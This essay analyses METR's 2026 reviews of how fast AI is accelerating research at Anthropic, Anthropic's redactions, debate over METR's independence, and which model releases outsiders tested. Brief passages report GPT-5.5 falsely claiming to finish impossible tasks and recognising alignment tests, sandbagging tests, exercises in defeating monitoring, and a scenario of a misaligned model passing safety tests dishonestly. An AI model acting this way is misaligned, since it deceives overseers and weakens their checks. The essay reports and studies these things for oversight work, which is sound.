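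By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Even an accurate answer would not show how fast AI is improving. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reason with a simple model. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if labour and computing power matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Algorithms are in turn only one source of better models, because developers also spend more computing power on training. If both sources normally contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, then the overall acceleration A from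 multiplying labour by L is:

A = (1 + √L) ÷ 2

| Speed-up reported by staff | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (lowest answer in February) | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 2× (median in February) | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 8× (highest answer in February) | 2.8× | 1.9× |
| 12× (average in October) | 3.5× | 2.2× |

On this model, Anthropic's researchers would have to become nine times as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra puts the figure at around ten, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that this is close to what staff reported. The agreement could be a coincidence, since both numbers are rough. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff do the same, their true speed-up is 8 and overall progress is 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so an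 ordinary error in self-assessment could lead the company to misjudge whether it has reached the threshold.

### The August report

In August, Anthropic directly addressed the possibility it had left out in February. Its *Risk Report* that month has a section on its revised threshold, and the company disclosed signs that automated research was speeding up, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review but had not done so when the report came out.

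METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a much larger study of Anthropic that autumn, so it could compare the public text with a private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

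METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, or almost twice the old pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it suggested more precision than the company had. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, which would be modest for a measurement like this, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a fair description. The company might have had commercial reasons to keep the underlying figures private, but a competitor would probably have learned little from an admission that the true figure might be above 2.

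In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. A company whose progress has just doubled in speed may still be some way from losing control of it.

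Anthropic's duties at the threshold begin only when Anthropic itself decides that a model has crossed it. According to Cotra, who works at METR, the company said in its filing to go public that autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had no part in the study and did not see its confidential evidence, interpreted METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

METR published its review 83 days after the report came out and 113 days after the end of the period the report covered. If Anthropic was then progressing at twice its old pace, it made more progress in those 113 days than it would previously have made in seven months.

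### What the company chooses to show

METR found all the mistakes by comparing one document with another. The survey questionnaire showed how little the answers could mean, Anthropic's correspondence revealed the missing answer, and the private report included the doubt that the public one left out. An outsider with only the published reports could have criticised the argument about full automation, but would have missed most of the rest.

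A reviewer is much less likely to notice evidence that the company never mentions. Suppose a company tracks ten equally good indicators of acceleration. The true figure is 2, and each indicator is typically off by 0.3 in either direction. If the company reports only the three lowest, their average will be about 1.7. A reviewer could check all three, find every calculation correct and still underestimate the acceleration.

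METR did not find that Anthropic had done this. In the February review, it considered the published summaries of the survey and of the pace of progress generally consistent with the private material it saw, apart from the miscounted answer. Some of the unpublished evidence would have strengthened Anthropic's case. But METR could compare the summaries only with material Anthropic had supplied, and a company could leave something out without meaning to mislead, for example because it didn't trust a measurement with an unfavorable result.

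Reviewers can reduce the problem by asking for specific data instead of accepting a prepared set. They can also ask for written assurances, as METR did in its 2025 tests of OpenAI's models. Independent evidence helps most, and it was decisive in METR's verdict on Opus 4.6.

The terms of a review determine how much the reviewer can ask for. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with only the report can check whether its argument is coherent, but they have to trust the results it gives.

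Anthropic could veto publication of that review, as it could with METR's review of the February report. It removed nothing from either. For the February review, it let METR say publicly that the work was under way, so a veto would have led people to ask what had happened to the review. METR wanted to end such vetoes and let companies remove only sensitive information. For METR's November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

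## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November review of the August Risk Report was a small part of a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November.

### What METR could see

The eleven weeks of work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had API access for ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

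METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to a passage from METR's assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic provided metrics on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning, and figures for the compute it spent in each domain. It also shared benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

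The compute and headcount figures in these records might help to identify the cause of faster progress. AI doing research, a large purchase of chips and a burst of hiring could all raise the models' scores in the same way.

### How much faster the models are improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa describes "about twice" as the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

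A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can check. News reports tended to leave out the "well-specified" qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own tests had found the models' research judgement much weaker, and its estimate does not show that this judgement is improving at the same pace.

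For the main measurement, METR compared how fast scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny also gives the results of METR's alternative calculations. The table converts these results into months of progress at the pace before October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Progress in one year, in months at the old pace |
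|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× | about 23 |
| 95% interval of the main estimate | 1.5× to 2.8× | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× | about 17 |

The confidence interval excludes a constant pace by a wide margin, but it assumes one method of analysis. Under the least favourable alternative, the acceleration almost disappears, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise in the scores.

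One such choice is whether to count models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. In that case, the following year would bring only normal progress, rather than the further two years' worth that a lasting acceleration would bring. The newer internal models make a single jump much harder to believe. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

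The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the main estimate. METR offered two explanations for why it is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration since then is not real and the lower estimate is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so a comparison across companies understates its progress. Outsiders cannot easily decide between the two because Anthropic calculates its index from internal results.

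The finding is somewhat more credible because it surprised the people who made it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thought they should have been less surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the Opus 5.5 system card.

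### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was substantially uncertain. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra progress is 0.9 of that pace. Without AI, progress would run at about 1.2 times the old pace if AI supplies 80% of the extra, or about 1.45 times if it supplies only half.

The guess applies to the current pace, not to the whole year. METR thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Cotra takes METR to mean that a mixture of causes may have started the acceleration, but that automation is probably the large majority of the reason it has continued. This is plausible because a new training method or a batch of new chips can raise the pace for a few months, and by the time the effect fades, better models may be doing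 enough of the research to sustain it.

The timing is still a reason for doubt. By Anthropic's measure, AI carried out only 1% of the company's research and development with broad supervision in March 2026, five months after the acceleration began. This suggests that people made most research decisions during the first half of the period. Anthropic had also traced the gains in Mythos Preview to its human researchers. The 1% figure does not refute METR's guess, however, because AI can help a great deal without being in charge, for instance by writing most of the code.

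Readers cannot weigh the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The full text would give readers more evidence, but it might not settle the cause.

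Some public evidence points in the same direction as METR's guess. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used several standard economic models to estimate what this implied about their total research output. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as useful as before 2025 and that the code was no more verbose. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

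Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about code quality is the weakest, since agents can write two lines where a person would have written one. If they do, the eightfold increase is really fourfold. Slightly more than doubling output would also not be enough to double the pace of AI progress.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra used the simple model described in the last section to work backwards from METR's estimate and ask how much AI must be helping each researcher.

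The first step concerns algorithms. If they normally contribute half of AI progress and training compute contributes the other half, algorithms alone can double the total only by supplying three times as much as before. In general, if algorithms normally contribute a share s, and overall progress speeds up by a factor A, algorithmic progress has to speed up by

x = 1 + (A − 1) ÷ s

For a doubling, x is 3 if the share is one half and 2.5 if it is two thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of about 2.5 to 3. Anthropic's figures for 2018 to 2024 imply a share of about 60% and an x of about 2.7, if improvements made after the main training run count as algorithmic. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both METR's estimate and AI's share of the credit are uncertain.

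To get from algorithms to researchers' labour, the second step, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which output depends on the product of its inputs, each raised to a power. If labour L and experimental compute C matter equally, research output is proportional to √(L × C). With compute growing as before, researchers' labour must then rise by a factor of x², which is between 4 and 9.

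The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight is w instead of one half, labour has to rise by a factor of x to the power 1/w.

| Required speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour matters less (w = 0.3) | Labour and compute matter equally (w = 0.5) | Labour matters more (w = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 4× | 2.7× |
| 2.5× | 21× | 6.3× | 3.7× |
| 3× | 39× | 9× | 4.8× |

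Cotra then raises the answer to around 10 to allow for discoveries getting harder to find. Suppose research effort has to double for each year of progress at the old pace, and hiring and new chips normally provide this growth. At twice the pace, effort has to quadruple in a year, but normal growth still only doubles it. If AI made researchers six times as fast at the start of the year, it would have to make them about twelve times as fast by the end to sustain the new pace. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain.

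In the informal polls described in the last section, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12. Whether this is comparable to Cotra's 10 depends on what the staff meant. Cotra's 10 means that a researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking, as if ten days passed at Anthropic for each day outside. Cotra doubts that the company could have achieved this by hiring any number of people, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

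Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a test for this kind of claim. If AI gave Anthropic a fourfold speed-up, the company would be just as well off with no AI but with each technical employee doing four hours of work every hour. In April 2026, the author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even this level.

People answering a quick poll may have been thinking of something narrower, such as coding speed. If coding used to take 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes it twelve times as fast, a day's work now takes 45% of a day (5% for coding and 40% for everything else), so the researcher is only about 2.2 times as fast overall. In Cotra's model, with equal weights and an equal split between compute and algorithms, that would raise the pace of AI progress by about a quarter.

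Cotra also assumes that AI caused the doubling and calculates how much AI would have to have helped, so her arithmetic is not evidence that AI was responsible. METR's central figures are a 1.9-fold acceleration with 80% of the increase due to AI. For these to hold, algorithmic progress must be about 2.4 times as fast and labour about 6 times as fast, before adjusting for harder discoveries. If labour were really only 3 times as fast, most of the acceleration would need another explanation.

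Finally, a Cobb-Douglas function assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, which may not be true of real experiments. If a training run takes a week, a researcher who thinks faster still has to wait a week for the result. In that case the labour needed for a doubling could be far higher than 10, or no amount might be enough.

These limits matter most for predicting what happens next. If a doubling of progress soon produces models that speed up research even more, the effect compounds, and Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot check this.

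### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. But METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed that threshold, and Cotra concluded that the company had crossed it.

Cotra's reading relies on two parts of the policy's test: the doubling compared with the past and the plausible link to automated research. METR's estimate of "around twice", with most of the acceleration due to AI, roughly satisfies both.

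However, the policy's other comparison, with the pace Anthropic would expect now without AI, is harder to satisfy. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and double that is 2.4, so a pace of 2 is not enough. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one, which is still within the range that would not surprise METR. METR did not intend its guess for such a precise calculation, but the example shows that whether the policy's test is met can depend on how much of the speedup is credited to AI.

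The baseline is uncertain too. METR compared the recent pace with an average over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest rate over at least three generations of models. If one stretch was faster than the average, doubling the average would not meet the policy's test. But AI was already writing a growing share of Anthropic's code in 2025, and if that help raised the earlier pace, the true acceleration is larger than METR's estimate.

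The policy also covers AI capabilities as a whole, including judgement and other work that the index measures poorly. The published evidence puts Anthropic too close to the threshold for the measurement to show which side it is on. Cotra's reading is reasonable, and it is also the more cautious one for a threshold meant to give early warning.

Anthropic has since said that it "broadly" agrees with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, wrote this in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), a letter of 4 December to a British parliamentary committee. White did not mention the threshold and instead cited an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had published that week, which proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

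In a parliamentary question of 30 November, the MP David Reed referred to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Neither the question nor the minister's answer linked the pause to the threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

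Accounts by Cotra and Mowshowitz indicate how the redactions affected METR's main findings.

| Finding | What readers can see | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | Estimates from the capabilities index, with alternative calculations | A wide range of other evidence for the acceleration |
| AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration | METR's rough figure of 80% | METR's reasons for believing it |
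| Nothing METR saw would prevent further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Readers can therefore partly check the first finding, but they can hardly check the other two, which matter more for the danger of a runaway process. Mowshowitz inferred that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but readers who doubt METR's judgement have no way to check.

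Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit. A list of the training methods or research tasks that gained most from AI could tell competitors where to invest, and helping them catch up would also increase the danger METR was studying. But the same information would help outside scientists and governments judge how close that danger is. Cotra had argued in September that outside scientists have different incentives when making such judgements, because they would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less than company employees from going faster.

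Cotra also thought that publishing the evidence makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. METR's investigation of the OpenAI hacking incident that summer came close to this ideal. Cotra, who worked on it, thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as Cotra could, which was not true of the Anthropic study.

The dispute reached the British parliament on 27 November, when Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete text of METR's report by 4 December. If the company refused, he asked it to justify each cut, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

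White declined on the day of the deadline and gave the same general reason as before. Anthropic accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off it continues to assess. The letter did not justify individual redactions.

Liam Byrne replied within hours in a letter with the same title as White's, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic could keep commercial secrets out of print and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

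Byrne's second request is harder to refuse, because Anthropic's argument is about what competitors would learn from publication, and they would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless someone leaked it. Anthropic could reasonably worry that each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, but METR's staff had already seen the material, so the company evidently accepts that outsiders can keep its secrets. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

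### METR's terms and the company's access

The study followed terms that METR published on 14 October 2026 as part of its approach to risk assessment. The terms let the company redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that the company made redactions and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material.

These terms are clearly better than the vetoes that OpenAI and Anthropic held over much of METR's earlier work. A company with a veto can suppress a bad conclusion, and readers may never know there was one. With the new terms, the conclusion should still be published, and readers should learn when evidence is missing. But Anthropic decides what is too sensitive to publish, and the terms don't limit how much it can remove, as the November assessment showed.

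The day after METR published its terms, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Amodei had promised this in September, and the company had also signed a White House accord committing it to work with outside evaluators. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see the information and share their evidence and reasoning with the public. The stated aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

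Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

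The announcement came only two weeks before the acceleration study ended, so METR's later work may better show how useful this access is. An evaluator with an account on the company's systems can look for evidence that nobody thought to offer. This partly solves the selective disclosure problem that limited METR's reviews of the Risk Reports.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Another group could not repeat the acceleration study without the same access to the same data, and Anthropic withheld the details that would let outsiders check the analysis on paper.

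Deep access also makes METR a target for anyone who wants Anthropic's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, someone stole a key to public models. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. The May attempt failed, but METR considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. If attackers stole a company's data from METR, other companies would have a strong argument for refusing similar access.

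### The debate about METR's independence

Amodei's September essay promising the access compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No". Gyges credited METR with professionalism and candour, but objected that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small to monitor the company and unable to stay if Anthropic wants it gone.

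METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that this disclosure understates the conflict of interest. The rules for financial auditors would generally treat someone as conflicted if they or their manager had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

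Gyges also questioned METR's finances. The tokens that METR accepts from AI companies are worth a great deal and are the companies' main product. METR also has indirect links to Anthropic through donors. The main funders of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that the money was always likely to reach METR, but admitted having no proof.

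The second problem is that even a fully independent METR would have too few staff to keep track of everything Anthropic does. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has about 35, and Gyges believed that only a small fraction of those 35 evaluate models.

The last objection is that METR has no authority. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government and can have people prosecuted. Gyges thought Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight.

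In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had already disclaimed the role that Gyges says it cannot fill, and the comparison with bank supervisors came from Amodei. These facts defend METR's honesty more than the arrangement itself, because the public may still rely on METR as if it were a supervisor.

Anthropic partly addressed these problems in its October announcement, where it said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is also working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would put more people on the work and make it less likely that they all share the same friends and blind spots. But a rule about equity doesn't address friendships, and METR still needs free access to Anthropic's models for much of its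 other research.

METR's conduct in 2026 counts against the strongest version of the charge. It publicly said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold the company had publicly said it had not reached. An evaluator anxious to please its host would have left out both criticisms. In the November study, METR also told readers plainly that most of its best evidence was missing.

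Still, the study was not a severe test of METR's independence. Amodei had already named accelerating AI research as a chief concern in September, so the main finding supported the company's public position. Evidence of rapid progress may also appeal to investors, as the company is about to sell shares. A harder test would be for METR to publish, against Anthropic's wishes, a finding that the company had broken a safety commitment or hidden a serious incident.

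Whether two and a half people were too few depends on what METR is trying to do. They were enough to study one question for eleven weeks and produce an estimate that changed informed people's minds. They could not have checked every day whether all of Anthropic was following its safety rules, which is closer to what Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors implies.

Neither METR's terms nor Anthropic's announcement answers the objection about authority. The terms protect METR's right to publish once it has done the work, but they do not oblige Anthropic to give it access again. Anthropic is under some pressure to continue the access, because its promise was public and ending access soon after a critical finding would embarrass it. That pressure is weakest against less visible steps, such as redacting more, answering questions slowly or giving the next study to a different evaluator.

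## Releases and internal models without an outside test

Most of the leading models released since mid-2025 have no public record of an outsider testing their AI research capability before release, although METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. The clearest example is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, because OpenAI let outsiders test it for several other dangers.

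### GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as outside evaluators for biology. For cybersecurity it lists Irregular, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested the model for sandbagging. OpenAI itself ran all four of the card's tests for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the card for a related model, lists no outside evaluation of self-improvement either.

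Two of the four tests were Monorepo-Bench and OPQA, which OpenAI soon replaced because of flaws. OPQA had 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had the best score, 5.8%. On the debugging test, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, which was not a significant improvement on GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 was also less reliable on bugs that had taken researchers longer to fix, even when OpenAI counted partial explanations as successes.

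In the self-improvement section of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI twice states that GPT-5.4 Thinking fell short of the High threshold, but gives no verdict on GPT-5.5. OpenAI probably copied the text from the previous card. The below-High rating was probably right for GPT-5.5 too, since GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on the same debugging test four months later and OpenAI still placed it below High. But an outside evaluator who had to endorse the section would probably have noticed the mistake.

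Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deception and sabotage, so its results do not show how good the model is at research. They do have some bearing on whether researchers can rely on the model's reports of its own work. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo found no sandbagging, but in one of its tests the model showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform.

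### Which releases outsiders tested

The table covers the main releases from mid-2025 to early December 2026. "Not found" means there is no known public record of a test before release. METR also measures the time horizons of many public models after release, but the table omits those measurements because they come too late to affect the release decision.

| Developer | Model | Released or announced | Outside test of AI research capability before release | Record |
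|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes, by METR | METR's list |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Yes, by METR | METR's list |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Between November 2025 and April 2026 | Not found | Not on METR's list |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Not found | System card has only OpenAI's own tests |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Preview in June, wide release in July 2026 | Yes, by METR | METR's list |
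| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not found | System card has only OpenAI's own tests |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Not found | Not on METR's list |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | August 2025 to mid-2026 | Not found | No report on METR's list |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes, by METR and Epoch AI | Anthropic's system card |
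| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | METR tested it; not found whether before release | METR's short evaluation |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Mid-2026 to September 2026 | Not found under these names | Not on METR's list |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Not found | Not on METR's list |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Yes, by METR | METR's summary, also in the system card |
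| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Yes, by METR | METR's list |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes, an early version, by METR | METR's published assessment |
| Google | Gemini models before Gemini 4 | Mid-2025 to autumn 2026 | Not found | Not on METR's list |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Not found | Google's report covers outside tests in other areas only |
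| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | Not found | Not on METR's list |
| Meta | All models | Mid-2025 to December 2026 | Not found | Not on METR's list |
| xAI | Grok 4 and later models | Mid-2025 to December 2026 | Not found | Not on METR's list |

Seven models, three from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, have a clear record of an outside test before release, and METR took part in all seven. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol came out with a limited preview of the model, which OpenAI began at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the wider launch is dated 9 July, about two weeks later.

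The most capable models did not always get an outside test. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's capabilities index in October, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them. Of these four, only Opus 5.5 has a recorded outside test under its own name. GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model that OpenAI released with a High rating for self-improvement, has none. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the model was High, but an outside evaluator could have examined how far it was from Critical.

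A missing record doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. METR's list leaves out its work on Mythos 5.1, and METR lists no report on Amazon's Nova Premier, though it evaluated that model. A company might also have hired a tester privately, though a secret test wouldn't reassure the public.

METR's updates and its list of assessments also include ten exercises it did in the same period that were not tests of an individual new model.

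| Kind of work | Company and date of publication | Did it address AI research capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of whole companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (May 2026); Anthropic alone (November 2026) | Yes |
| Review of a company's argument about automated research | Anthropic (May and November 2026) | Yes, mainly through the company's evidence |
| Review of a company's argument about sabotage or misalignment | Anthropic (October 2025, March and October 2026) | Not as its main subject |
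| Review of testing methods | OpenAI, for its open-weight gpt-oss models (October 2025) | METR advised on OpenAI's own experiments |
| Attempts to defeat internal monitoring | Anthropic (March 2026); OpenAI (October 2026) | No |

In the May review, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and did not test the model itself. Google and Meta appear in this table only because they joined METR's pilot, and xAI doesn't appear.

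### Why a test at release comes late

A developer's own staff are the first to use a model for AI research, so a test just before release may come after the model has helped build its successor.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, takes this argument further. If a model with harmful goals takes over the research and builds a successor that shares them, the successor may be able to pass safety tests dishonestly or influence the company's decision on whether to release it. The best time to intervene is therefore before the first model starts doing the research. In 2025, METR called for earlier tests and for forecasts of a model's capabilities before training begins. It also called for stronger protection for whistleblowers, because outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing whether a company follows its policy on internal use.

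Claude Mythos Preview shows how long the delay can be. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026, according to the same post, and announced the model six weeks later. The public still could not use it four months after internal use began. Even METR's test in March probably came after Anthropic's staff had started using the model.

Those months could matter a great deal. *Concerning macrostrategic implications*, a post about government restrictions on Claude Fable 5, contrasts the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff informally reported with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.55-fold speedup. Even at Greenblatt's figure, researchers would do a little over six months' work in four months.

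The public version of a model may also be worse at research than the one staff use. According to the same post, Anthropic deliberately weakened the machine learning abilities of the public Fable 5, then softened the restrictions after criticism. Such restrictions can stop competitors from using the model to catch up. But a tester with only the restricted version would underestimate what Anthropic's researchers could do with the unrestricted one.

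### How far internal models are ahead

METR's November study of Anthropic included a chart of public and internal models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) used the chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The internal model led by about 5 points on average. The average was between 4.5 and 5.4 points under other assumptions, including one about a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable.

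Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the trend as 29 points a year. METR estimated the recent pace at 1.9 times the earlier pace, so if 29 points a year is the recent pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year.

| Internal lead, in index points | At the recent pace | At the pace before October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 1.7 (dprkay's comparison) | about 3 weeks | about 6 weeks |
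| 4.5 | 1.9 months | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 2.1 months | 3.9 months |
| 5.4 | 2.2 months | 4.2 months |

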